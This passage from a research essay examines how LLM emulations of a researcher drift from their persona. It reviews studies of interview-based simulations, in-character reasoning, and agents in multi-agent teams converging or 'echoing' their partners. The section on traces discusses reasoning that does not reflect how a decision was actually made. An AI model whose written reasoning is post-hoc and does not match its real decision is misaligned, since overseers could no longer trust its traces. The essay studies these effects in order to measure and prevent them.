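Normalizing is fair in that a simulation can't be expected to match answers that the person herself doesn't repeat. But a normalized accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulation given no information about the person gets 75%. The interview provided about half of the possible improvement. A short self-description provided almost none, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to specify a researcher in a paragraph.

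Fine-tuning a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers raised accuracy to 75.2%. However, that model had trained on the same questions used in the test, so it might do less well on new ones.

The interviews helped much less with decisions. In the economic games, simulations based on interviews missed the participants' choices by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Simulations based on demographics alone missed by 0.27, and the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without capturing how they act on them when incentives change. An emulated researcher would face the same difficulty, because whether it actually drops a failing project matters more than whether it says it would.

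The interview transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or roughly 9,000 tokens, so a whole interview could stay in the context for an entire run. Summarizing it would save space with little apparent loss, since replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered survey accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. However, even a random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1%, so the survey questions don't seem to depend much on detail, unlike a simulation that has to reproduce a researcher's exact reason for distrusting a benchmark.

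These figures all measure fidelity at the start of a run. Each time, the model had the person's information in its prompt, and no long stretch of work separated that information from the question. The 87% therefore does not measure how the simulation would answer after 100,000 tokens of research.

Another of the study's comparisons would be useful for detecting drift. For 200 participants, simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 64% of the time. Simulations based on demographics alone matched the person 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75% of the time. If a simulation began a long run with the first pair of figures and ended with something like the second, it would have become less like the person and more generic.

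An emulation of a well-known scientist might not need a new interview. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations of real people from existing public interviews and scores them against held-out answers. The questions that produced those answers could also be used to test for drift during a run.

### Judges and school boards

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, measured simulations of real people over time. They collected public Zoom recordings of an appeals court in Washington, D.C., a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council. Three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, then played the judges, board members and councillors in simulated meetings. Some models had only a prompt with a profile, sample remarks and statistics about how the person spoke, while others were also fine-tuned on the transcripts.

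A classifier trained on the real transcripts guessed who was speaking in each simulated turn. The researchers compared its accuracy in the first and last tenth of each meeting. The average absolute change was 0.128 for models given only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons.

The advantage of fine-tuning is less general than those averages suggest. Four of the 18 comparisons, all from the court, show very large changes without fine-tuning, averaging 0.37, compared with 0.11 with it. The reported figures imply that in the other 14, the average change was about 0.06 without fine-tuning and 0.07 with it. Fine-tuning seems to have prevented some severe failures in one setting rather than reduced drift everywhere.

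Some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognize as the meeting went on. (One figure caption defines the change in the opposite direction, but the text and the definition of the measure support this reading.) Merrill and Srivastava point out that the training examples always included earlier dialogue, so the start of a simulated meeting was unfamiliar to the models. As dialogue accumulated, the context became more like the training examples. This could explain a weak start but probably not steady improvement, because the software kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of conversation, which a few dozen short turns would fill.

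That limit also left the speakers with almost no memory of the meeting, so whatever kept them in character was in the prompt or the parameters. When the researchers removed the prompt, the classifier still recognized the fine-tuned speakers in 20% to 22% of turns, about as often as it recognized the others with their full prompts (21% to 23%). Fine-tuning could therefore give an emulation some protection if its scaffold lost the persona specification, as happened to the agent called Paul. With the full prompt, though, the fine-tuned speakers were recognized in 39% to 45% of turns, so losing it still cut their recognition rate by about half.

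The classifier measured how people talk. The researchers also had a model judge whether each speaker's votes matched what that speaker had said earlier in the simulated meeting. Fine-tuning lowered this score in four of six comparisons of models and training formats. The speakers sounded more like the real officials, but their votes didn't reliably follow from their arguments. The study didn't test whether the real officials would have voted that way.

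### Characters that edit their own profiles

In *MicroVerse*, Ng and colleagues gave memory and reflection to 25 invented characters who compete for water in a desert. Each character has a fixed original profile and an editable copy that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. When the importance ratings of a character's new memories reach a threshold, the model reads both profiles and some important memories, then decides whether to edit the copy. All the characters ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

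The researchers tried three thresholds, with one run of 40 time steps for each:

| Reflection threshold | Revisions | Average step of first revision | Characters alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 of 25 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 of 25 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 of 25 |

More frequent reflection led to more revisions, as expected, since each reflection is a chance to revise. But only eight of the 75 characters across the three runs revised anything, and a character that died of thirst early could not, so the results are weak evidence of which way profiles tend to change.

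In a pilot of nine longer runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which were about not deceiving oneself, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." One character, Hale, is a water trader whose original profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". In one run he revised his profile five times without completing a trade, and ended up describing himself as "capable of self-deception".

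This sounds more like a thoughtful AI assistant than a profiteer, so it could be reversion that the character has written into its own profile. The prompt could also be the cause, since it shows two versions of the self side by side and may suggest that a change is due. Ng and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they haven't yet run the same simulation without assigned personas. If characters with no profile also began to examine themselves honestly, the model would be the more likely source.

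Keeping the two profiles separate is useful in any case, because the decision prompt includes both and an edit never hides the original. A system that stored only the latest version would have no record of the character it started with.

### Consistent but idle

Even a complete record of the past doesn't guarantee a lifelike character. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin et al., 2026) simulated ten invented people for 60 days. It compared its own system, which keeps background and personality fixed while goals and knowledge change, with four simpler methods that prompted a model to continue the story directly. Three of these gave the model a running history of the characters' actions, and the fourth gave it a summary plus the last three days. With the simpler methods, between 60% and 74% of actions were near-duplicates of others, compared with 22% in the full system.

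One of the repetitive methods scored higher than the full system, 56.5 out of 100 against 52.1, on whether changes in a character followed from its earlier experience. When Gong and colleagues stopped characters from forming new long-term goals in a 14-day continuation, the same score rose from 53.6 to 58.5. By the second week, though, these characters had no active project 30% of the time, compared with 1% in the full system, and a character that does little has few chances to contradict itself.

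The researchers ran each condition only once, and they say their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not fidelity to real individuals. The result still matters for an emulated researcher with a large memory of its own work. The emulation could match its past perfectly by repeating it, and stop having the new ideas that made the original worth emulating.

### What a scaffold should let an emulation rewrite

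Stored memory preserves a persona when the person's own words stay unchanged and are in the model's context when it makes decisions they bear on. It changes the persona when the model's conclusions about the person take up context space that could hold those words, or replace them in a profile. None of these studies tested both reflection and fidelity to a real person over a long run, so how fast the persona would change is unknown.

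One could test whether retrieval or reflection contributes to drift by running three copies of an Okerlund emulation on the same project. The first would keep her whole interview in the context, the second would split it into records in a memory stream, and the third would do the same but also write reflections about her. All three would periodically answer questions that she had answered in a second interview, which none of them had seen. If the second copy did worse than the first, retrieval would be losing some of what she said. If only the third did worse, the reflections would be the likely cause.

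Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to treat reflections about the research differently from reflections about Okerlund. A conclusion that the training trick's gain comes from one data source is based on experiments, and the emulation will need it later. But if the emulation concludes that Okerlund likes to confirm results on several benchmarks, its only evidence is its own behavior, which is evidence about the emulation and not about her. A scaffold could let the emulation store conclusions about the research freely but not edit her profile, although that would also block any change of outlook she might have endorsed.

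## Whether the character extends into the chain of thought

A scaffold can put Okerlund's own words into the context just before a decision, but the model might not use them. Many current models are *reasoning models*, trained to write a long chain of thought before an answer or a tool call. An emulation built on one of these could write every report in Okerlund's voice while reasoning as the default assistant.

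### Three traces for one decision

Suppose a second replication of the training trick has just failed, with the right settings, and the emulation must decide what to do next. The three reasoning traces below are invented. In the first, the model reasons as Okerlund:

> That's two. The settings were right both times. The gain came from one data source, and I never much believed it. I'm dropping this.

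In the second, it reasons as an assistant about what she would do:

> I'm playing Ruth Okerlund. According to her profile, she abandons a line of work after two failed replications. This is the second, so she would stop here. I should write the log entry in short declarative sentences.

In the third, it solves the problem in its own way and restyles the result:

> It failed again, but two failures could be noise. Training for longer might recover the gain, so I'll change that and rerun. The log entry should sound like Okerlund: "Second replication failed. Training was too short. Running it again."

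Someone chatting with a fictional pirate sees only the pirate's replies, so it hardly matters if the model worked out an ordinary answer and then added the accent. But people would emulate a researcher mainly for her judgment, and in the third trace the model writes like her without it. The log entry sounds right, but she wouldn't run that experiment. Tool calls have almost no voice, so the trace may be the only text in which anyone could notice the problem.

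Reasoning *about* Okerlund may work as well as reasoning as her. A colleague who knows her well could predict her decision without thinking the way she does. *ActorMind* (2026), a system for spoken role-play, has the model reason like a human actor performing a part. But a model that reasons about Okerlund may not always consider what she would do. It probably will when a replication fails, since her profile mentions replications, but it may not when it makes a small choice about which data to exclude while debugging.

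Reasoning as a character also means accepting the character's mistakes. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a rubric that requires reasoning to follow the character's worldview "rather than arriving at objectively 'optimal' conclusions". A faithful emulation of Okerlund would therefore stop after two attempts even if a third were worth making.

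### Step-by-step reasoning can make role-play worse

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks. Seventeen ordinary models, including GPT-4 Turbo and versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The other seven were early reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The characters were mostly fictional.

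Reasoning before replying tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. The clearest decline was on CroSS-MR, a set of 445 multiple-choice questions about why a character did something. Scores fell for 16 of the 17 models, and the average fell from 52.5% to 42.8%. On CharacterEval, which uses a trained scoring model to rate replies, scores fell for ten models and rose for seven, and the average barely changed (2.53 to 2.52). Scores tended to rise on RoleBench, which measures word overlap with reference replies, and InCharacter, a set of personality interviews.

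Feng and colleagues tried to find out why reasoning hurt by examining cases in which a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did worse with it. They attributed the decline to *attention diversion*, in which working on the problem distracts the model from the role, and *style drift*, in which the formal, structured style of the reasoning carries over into the reply. Style drift can't explain the decline on CroSS-MR, though, because there the model only chooses an option from a list.

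Some of the decline may also come from the scoring. On English questions about characters' backgrounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.2%, while a Llama model trained on R1's output scored 97.1%. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to account for the entire gap. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 83.1% to 46.1% on the same questions when it reasoned first. The software may have failed to find the answers in some models' longer responses.

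### Thinking the character's thoughts

Feng's models reasoned in a general way, whereas *Guess What I am Thinking* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a character's thoughts. Its benchmark, ROLETHINK, uses the novels of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, in which each chapter follows one character's point of view. The researchers masked 405 passages of thought by 22 characters and had models fill them in from the preceding text and information about the character. Another 211 items cover scenes in which the books don't give the character's thoughts, so their reference thoughts are based on analyses by fans and literary experts.

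Human raters scored how much of the reference each generated thought covered, from 1 to 5. On the original passages, Claude 3.5 scored 2.5 with a short profile of the character and 3.2 with the researchers' method, MIRROR, which retrieves relevant memories, predicts how other characters will react and condenses the results into a thought. On the analysis-based items, the scores were 3.7 and 4.4 respectively, so models were better at writing a plausible thought than at recovering the one in the book. Even the lower scores may overstate the models' ability, because these famous novels were probably in their pre-training data.

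Three literature experts then analyzed samples of the generated thoughts. The models kept each character's voice and vocabulary, but the thoughts were more logically connected and less emotionally complex than the references. The models conveyed anger and fear better than suppressed guilt or conflicted loyalty. Similarly, a model simulating the scientist Okerlund might reason in her short sentences but give a neat argument where she would have had a vague suspicion about the data.

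Xu and colleagues also found that writing a character's thoughts first improved performance on CroSS-MR, the benchmark on which Feng's models did worst. With only a short profile, GPT-4o rose from 57.8% to 60.9% and Claude 3.5 from 65.9% to 69.0%. This suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than whether the model reasons at all. However, all five models improved by between 3.05 and 3.15 points on both CroSS-MR and LifeChoice, a test of characters' decisions. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so the size of the effect needs an independent check.

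The information in the thoughts also seems to matter. Claude 3.5 scored 64.4% on LifeChoice with MIRROR, 58.1% with no written thoughts, and 55.3% with MIRROR but without its memory retrieval. An Okerlund emulation that reasons at length in her voice without consulting her records might likewise do worse than one that answers directly.

### Role reminders in the training data

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, tried to fix both of the problems that Feng and colleagues had named. Their method, *Role-Aware Reasoning*, works as follows:

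1. A larger reasoning model receives a first-person template that begins with the character's name and profile. It then prompts for what the character feels, what their experience suggests, what they want and what they plan to say.
2. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the resulting traces and replies. The smaller model doesn't see the template, so it has to learn to reason this way unprompted.
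3. The larger model writes more traces for analytical and emotional scenes, in a factual style and in a more personal one. Traces whose style suits the scene become good examples, and mismatched ones become bad examples.
4. The smaller model learns to prefer the good examples by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big[\pi(y^{+}\mid x) - \pi(y^{-}\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the scene, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the good and bad traces, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to each. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the good trace becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

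The training data covered 95 characters from films and television. The table compares the resulting model with simpler versions of the same model on two benchmarks. Attribute consistency, a part of CharacterBench, measures whether the model's replies match the facts in its profile.

| Version of the model | CharacterBench average | Attribute consistency | SocialBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies only | 3.19 | 3.64 | 57.2 |
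| Trained on ordinary reasoning traces | 3.57 | 4.14 | 61.1 |
| The same, with reasoning switched off | 3.49 | 4.06 | 59.2 |
| The same, forced to reason for longer | 3.05 | 2.58 | 61.5 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.69 | 4.23 | 65.4 |

Role-Aware Reasoning has the highest averages, but most of the improvement on CharacterBench came from training on ordinary traces. About four-fifths of the gain from ordinary traces remained when the model answered without reasoning, so it came mainly from changes to the model's parameters, and reasoning before each reply added little. Recall of long conversations, one part of SocialBench, fell from 62.5 with training on replies alone to 52.9 with Role-Aware Reasoning, which is a poor sign for long runs.

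A more in-character trace doesn't seem to guarantee a much more in-character reply. When Tang and colleagues used the role reminders without the style training, a judge model rated the traces as more relevant to the character than ordinary ones (3.81 against 3.54 out of 5), but the CharacterBench average rose only from 3.57 to 3.60. The two scores come from different judges, so the changes aren't directly comparable.

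The template would suit Okerlund badly. Its first question is what the character feels, which is reasonable for a film character who has just been insulted. Better questions for Okerlund might be which control the result still needs and how many replications have failed.

### Separate layers of thought

Work in 2026 has mostly continued to train models to reason in character. *Character-R1* (2026) and *CRPO* (2026) use reinforcement learning methods designed for role-play, which could partly counteract the pull of training on results alone. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model think in two layers, the character's first-person thoughts and the model's own third-person reasoning. The trained version of Qwen3 32B beat the original by about 30 points on one role-play benchmark and 15 on another.

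Two layers of reasoning could be useful for an emulated researcher. The model could reason as an assistant about how to format a tool call, and as Okerlund about whether the experiment is worth running. A reader could also check in which layer the model made the decision. But the same model writes both layers, and a label on a paragraph doesn't prove that the paragraph had any effect.

### Longer traces and longer runs

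Tang's experiment with forced reasoning is the closest available evidence on the effect of length. The researchers replaced the token that would have ended the trace with a word such as "wait", so the model kept going. The model's attribute consistency fell from 4.14 to 2.58, while its moral stability score rose from 4.78 to 4.96. This would fit a move toward the default assistant, though the study didn't test for one. Xu and colleagues, whose models wrote a character's thoughts and weren't forced to continue, found the opposite effect at shorter lengths. Longer thoughts generally helped up to about 300 tokens, especially with decisions, and added little after that.

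Both results concern the length of a single trace, not the length of a run. No published study seems to track how in-character reasoning changes over hundreds of agent steps. One could sample traces early and late in a run and sort them into the three kinds above. A shift from the first kind to the third might appear before any change in the emulation's reports.

Such a count would need to compare similar decisions at each point, since routine debugging would show few signs of Okerlund even in a perfect emulation. Third-person references are also ambiguous. "She would stop here" could come from a model working out how to play her, or from one that has lost the role, as the agent called Paul did when its description disappeared. If the developer releases only summaries of the traces, a neutral summary could remove the markers altogether.

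### What a trace shows about the decision

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested the assumption that a correct answer comes with a valid derivation. This is weaker than the common assumption that a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer. The researchers trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems for which a program can check every step, including whether each quantity was calculated from the right inputs. All the training traces were valid, but on the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

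In another experiment, the researchers paired each training problem with the trace from an unrelated problem. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82% of problems within the range of difficulty they had trained on. They solved nearly all problems that took up to four operations, but only about 20% of those that took fifteen. So a model can solve short problems whatever its trace contains, but it seems to need relevant content in the trace to solve long ones.

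These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than any model that could do research, and Puduppully and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether a trace faithfully reflects the model's computation. But they cite earlier studies in which larger models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers. Deciding to stop after two failures takes very few steps, so an emulation could decide without the trace and then write whatever reasoning usually comes before such a decision. Designing a series of experiments takes many steps, so the trace probably has more influence there.

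Training on in-character traces gives a further reason for caution, because researchers often add the thoughts after the reply is written. Du and colleagues built their data by "reverse engineering", and *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) includes a prompt that shows a model the reference reply and asks for the thought process behind it. The thoughts in such data explain a reply that already existed, so a model trained on them learns what a character's thoughts should look like, which may or may not be what determines its own next action. The role-play benchmark *FURINA* (2025) asks for a performance by instructing models to *show* reasoning that suits the character.

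An in-character trace is therefore weak evidence that Okerlund's judgment produced the decision. The truth probes described earlier support this, since a model could speak convincingly as Darwin while its activations still marked his errors as false. An out-of-character trace is also weak evidence against the emulation, because the second invented trace reads like an assistant's but ends with Okerlund's decision.

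### Testing the decision itself

A more direct approach ignores the trace and compares what the emulation does with what the original would do. LifeChoice does this for characters in novels. The best score Xu and colleagues reported was 64.4%, although their experts had found that models kept the characters' voices well in written thoughts. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares models' choices with those of human participants, and includes versions with step-by-step reasoning and with a student persona. For Okerlund, the test would use research decisions she has already made, selecting those that the model with no persona usually makes differently.

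Changing the specification would show whether it influences the decision. Researchers could specify in one set of runs that Okerlund abandons a line of work after two failed replications, and in another set that she does so after four. If the emulation stops after the second failure in 90% of the first set and 15% of the second, the rule is affecting what it does, whatever the traces look like. If it stops in 20% and 15%, it is probably deciding in its own way and restyling the result, even if every trace is in her voice. Researchers could repeat the comparison with the second failure at step 40 and at step 400. If the gap shrank from 75 points to 5, that would show the rule losing its influence as the run goes on. They should start separate runs for the two versions rather than edit the rule partway through, since the emulation's notes may already mention the original rule by then.

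This wouldn't distinguish reasoning as Okerlund from reasoning about her, but if both kept producing her decisions, the distinction would matter much less. It also wouldn't catch every decision that matches hers for the wrong reason. An emulation might stop after two failures because its computing budget was nearly used up, and the trace might show this. Researchers could check by giving it a larger budget and seeing whether it still stopped.

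## Convergence among agents given different roles

An emulated researcher may also have to work with other agents. Many research systems run several copies of one model, each assigned a different specialty, an arrangement intended to help the copies catch one another's mistakes. *Role convergence* occurs when agents given different roles come to judge and write alike. An Okerlund emulation in such a team would read a lot of text by other characters.

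### How one model becomes a team

The Virtual Lab, developed by researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, assigned a team of agents with different roles to work on the virus that causes COVID-19. The work took the agents only a few days, according to Stanford University (2025). They designed 92 nanobodies, which are tiny proteins that work like antibodies. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’* reports that two of them bound to recent variants in laboratory tests. Humans wrote about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions.

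Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab*, describe how the system works:

1. A human researcher writes short descriptions of two agents, a Principal Investigator and a Scientific Critic. Each description gives a title, an area of expertise, a goal and a role.
2. The Principal Investigator reads about the project and writes similar descriptions for several specialists, such as a computational biologist, with its own description as the model.
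3. The human sets the agenda for a team meeting. In each round every specialist responds, the critic looks for faults, and the Principal Investigator draws the discussion together and asks further questions.
4. After the last round, the Principal Investigator writes a summary and a recommendation. Later meetings receive the summaries of earlier ones.

The team can also hold several meetings in parallel, and the Principal Investigator then combines their results. The system's software, Zou Group's *virtual lab*, currently uses GPT-5.2 by default.

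### Why shared text pulls the copies together

If all the agents run on one model, they share its parameters and read the same discussion. Only their role descriptions differ, and these are short. The Principal Investigator's is about 55 words. If five agents each write 300 words in each of five rounds, the discussion comes to 7,500 words, and the role description is less than 1% of what the agent reads.

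An agent working alone can continue from its own earlier replies, which may help keep it in character. In this meeting, though, four-fifths of the discussion comes from other characters. The copies also share the same defaults, so they are likely to start from similar answers on any question the role descriptions don't settle. One agent then summarizes everyone's views in its own words, and the next meeting begins from that summary.

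A longer specification should help. A 6,500-word interview would take up a much larger share of an Okerlund emulation's context than a four-line description would.

Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, tried to limit convergence because they expected that agents without diversity might settle too quickly on similar solutions. Each agent has a research stance fixed in its system prompt, such as a preference for exploring or for working alone, and a private memory of its own work. However, all the agents can search one archive of accepted papers, and they review each other's work by the same four criteria, so they still share a lot of text.

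### Agreement, judgment and identity

A team might include an emulation of Okerlund and an emulation of a colleague who trusts the multiple-choice benchmark. If both conclude after a second failed replication that the training trick doesn't work, each may have reached that conclusion in character, so their agreement is not a sign of drift.

On the next project, the Okerlund emulation accepts a score on that benchmark without objecting. It has lost a way of judging that set it apart from the colleague. If it went further and wrote, "As someone who has relied on this benchmark for years, I'd trust the score," it would also have taken on the colleague's identity.

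A change of identity is the easiest to detect because it often appears explicitly in the agent's output. Loss of the simulated person's judgment matters most for an emulation, and researchers can detect it only by giving the agents new cases on which the people they simulate would disagree.

### National personas in 2024

An early study separated some of these outcomes. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents discuss questions about international relations, such as whether to admit Ukraine to the European Union. Each agent had a nationality and answered privately before and after the discussion.

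The second private answer helps distinguish persuasion from pressure. An agent that still holds its new opinion in private may have been persuaded, but many agents voiced the group's opinion and then returned to their own, which means they had only gone along with the others.

In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, that agent changed its private answer 46% of the time. Some of that was probably noise, because agents also changed their answers 15% of the time when all five had agreed from the start. In experiments with people, a single ally makes a dissenter much less likely to give in, but an ally made almost no difference here, with 44% of agents in a minority of two changing their answers. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model treats the other speakers as more text in its prompt, so that each opinion's influence is roughly proportional to how often it appears.

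The agent that spoke first sometimes changed its opinion before the other agents had said anything, apparently because the prompt listed their nationalities.

Agents rarely claimed a nationality that wasn't theirs. For example, an agent assigned to be Spanish might begin a message with "As the French agent". This happened in about one in 200 messages when the instructions asked agents to collaborate. It was rarer when the instructions asked them to debate, though the paper gives two different rates for debate, 0.018% and one in 2,000. The paper counted only explicit claims, so it would have missed an agent that argued like its French neighbor without saying so.

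The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-3.5. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that conformity in these models depended on the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. More developed personas showed some promise in reducing conformity.

### Reviewers who stop disagreeing

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured convergence in three kinds of work: reviewing code, screening job applicants and reviewing scientific papers. The paper-reviewing task used 1,950 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Three agents, given the roles of pragmatist, theorist and empiricist, each scored a paper from 1 to 10. A fourth agent then summarized the discussion, a fifth replied as the paper's author, and the reviewers scored the paper again. There were five rounds, and the researchers repeated the process ten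 times with different random seeds. In the main experiments, all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

The study defines three kinds of change. If $r_i^{(t)}$ is reviewer $i$'s score in round $t$, $\bar r^{(t)}$ is the average score, and the scale runs from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, then:

- *Conformity* means that the reviewers' scores become less spread out:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(r^{(t+1)}\big) < \operatorname{Var}\big(r^{(t)}\big)$$

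- *Polarization* means that the average moves closer to one end of the scale, so that $\min\big(|\bar r - r_{\min}|,\, |\bar r - r_{\max}|\big)$ gets smaller.
- *Inertia* means that the average changes less from one round to the next:

$$\big|\bar r^{(t+2)} - \bar r^{(t+1)}\big| < \big|\bar r^{(t+1)} - \bar r^{(t)}\big|$$

These invented scores show all three:

| Round | Pragmatist, theorist, empiricist | Variance | Average | Distance from nearest end | Change in average |
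|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 8 | 2.67 | 6.00 | 4.00 | – |
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 8 | 0.22 | 7.33 | 2.67 | 0.33 |

In most of the real set-ups, the variance fell by about half or more. The average moved by up to half a point toward an end of the scale, and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first.

The variance can halve while reviewers keep most of their differences. If every reviewer moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the panel's average, the variance is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$, so moving 30% of the way reduces it to 49% of its original value. Inertia is also weak evidence of a problem, since any discussion that reaches a conclusion will show it.

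The effects on the work are more worrying. In peer review, the gap between the average scores of different research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas scored low whichever model the researchers used. This suggests that the agents in the three roles were converging on preferences the models already had, which would be a form of reversion. Confirming this would require comparing the panel's final scores with those of a reviewer without a role.

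In the hiring test, the researchers gave one evaluator biased instructions for two rounds and then removed the instructions. The other evaluators' scores also became biased and stayed biased afterward. A drifting emulation might affect its teammates in the same way, and restoring its specification wouldn't necessarily undo the effect on them.

### Two attempted fixes

Repeating a discussion with a different random seed didn't prevent convergence. The panels' average scores varied somewhat between trials, but the same trends and biases appeared. The Virtual Lab's parallel meetings may therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent meetings would.

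Using several models in one team didn't solve the problem either, as all 16 mixed teams showed the same three trends. However, only the hiring teams used a different model for each evaluator. In code review, and apparently in peer review, the reviewers on a panel all used the same model, which differed from those of the other agents. The evidence that different models converge on each other therefore comes mostly from the hiring teams.

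Ganesh and colleagues measured the reviews' numerical scores but not their text. Two reviewers who both give a 7 could have different reasons, and a theorist who still checks the proofs has kept an important part of the role.

### Customers who start to sell

Echoing is a more obvious failure, in which an agent abandons its role and mirrors its partner. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues studied it in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. The agents had private goals and instructions. In one conversation, the agent meant to book a room began to speak like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

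A judge model looked for such lapses in conversations that ended in a deal. It agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time in a sample of 150. The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% across models. It was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for models without reasoning. Changing the reasoning effort between low, medium and high made almost no difference.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, but this isn't a general threshold because most conversations ended before turn 10. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the models that echoed least, did echo, they started around turn 3 or 4. A turn could also include up to ten model calls, so seven turns may involve many agent steps.

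Customer agents echoed their partners more often than seller agents did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may emphasize the business side of such conversations. If so, some echoing may be reversion to the default assistant, which resembles a polite hotel clerk much more than a demanding guest. The customer would then become more like a clerk whoever its partner was. Pairing two customers would help separate the explanations, because an agent that copies its partner would remain a customer, while one that reverts would start offering to help.

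Explicit instructions to represent only the customer reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds of conversations. Requiring the agent to name its role in every message worked better and brought the average down to 9%. That test left out the Gemini models, which included the worst performer.

More than 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so a developer who counted only deals would have missed the problem. The researchers found less echoing in conversations between doctors and patients, but they note that legitimate sharing of knowledge can look like a change of role. The boundaries between roles are also less clear in a research team than in a sale, since an Okerlund emulation can explain a colleague's argument fairly without taking on the colleague's role.

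### Simulated researchers who stay distinguishable

*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. They gave one agent 200 scientific tasks and had it consult a simulated researcher on each. The researcher had either no profile or one of four profiles with roughly 200 attributes each. One profile described an agronomist who valued accuracy and detailed guidance, and another described someone with a business background who preferred brief, direct messages.

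In the detailed analysis, GPT-6 Astra played both parts. The researchers compared embeddings of the final messages on the same tasks and could distinguish the two settings in all ten pairs. So copies of a current model don't all sound alike when given detailed profiles.

The working agent never saw the profiles, but its messages were also distinguishable, and it wrote more when the simulated researcher preferred detail. A persona can therefore influence another agent through conversation alone, which is how shared text would produce convergence in a team.

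The four profiles have different primary languages (Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin), and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language may account for some of the separation between them. They found no significant differences between profiles in how many missing facts the agent recovered by asking questions or in how often it used tools, so the profiles might have changed the manner of the collaboration more than the scientific decisions.

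The profiles also don't represent particular real researchers, so the study can't show whether a simulation stays faithful to a real person. Each simulated researcher took part only in short episodes with one working agent and never interacted with the other three. The result shows that detailed profiles can keep copies distinct when they work separately, but it doesn't show that they would stay distinct after working together on a long project.

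### When agreement is good deliberation

Scientists talk to each other partly to change their minds. If a theorist points out a gap in a proof, the pragmatist ought to lower her score, and the variance between scores will fall. In the simulated peer reviews, the author's replies gave the reviewers another reason to revise their scores. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the Virtual Lab, describes its agents as "gradually converging on research strategies" and treats this as a normal part of collaboration.

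Falling variance in a panel's scores doesn't show why its members converged. Scores of 3, 6 and 9 might become three 6s because the author corrected a misunderstanding and admitted a mistake, or because everyone moved to the middle.

The quality of the result is better evidence, but the findings are mixed. In the code-review test, which used a separate program to check for security flaws, discussion reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to half, but some types became more common in the code that the reviewers considered ready to use. *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (2025) found that a team of agents produced more novel research ideas than the best earlier method, but *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports that personas affected how agents reached consensus and did little for accuracy. A team can improve its output while its members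 lose their roles, so even a clear gain in quality wouldn't show that an emulation was still faithful.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

One useful control keeps the arguments the same and changes who makes them. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) did this with answers to graduate-level science questions and arguments about social issues. Changing only the speaker's assigned gender or race changed how often another agent adopted the speaker's position, with an average gap of 6.7 percentage points between the most and least trusted groups. Because the text was the same, its content can't explain that gap.

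The same study found that agents conformed more to partners who shared their persona. If this also holds when models simulate particular people, several copies of Okerlund would agree with one another too easily, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

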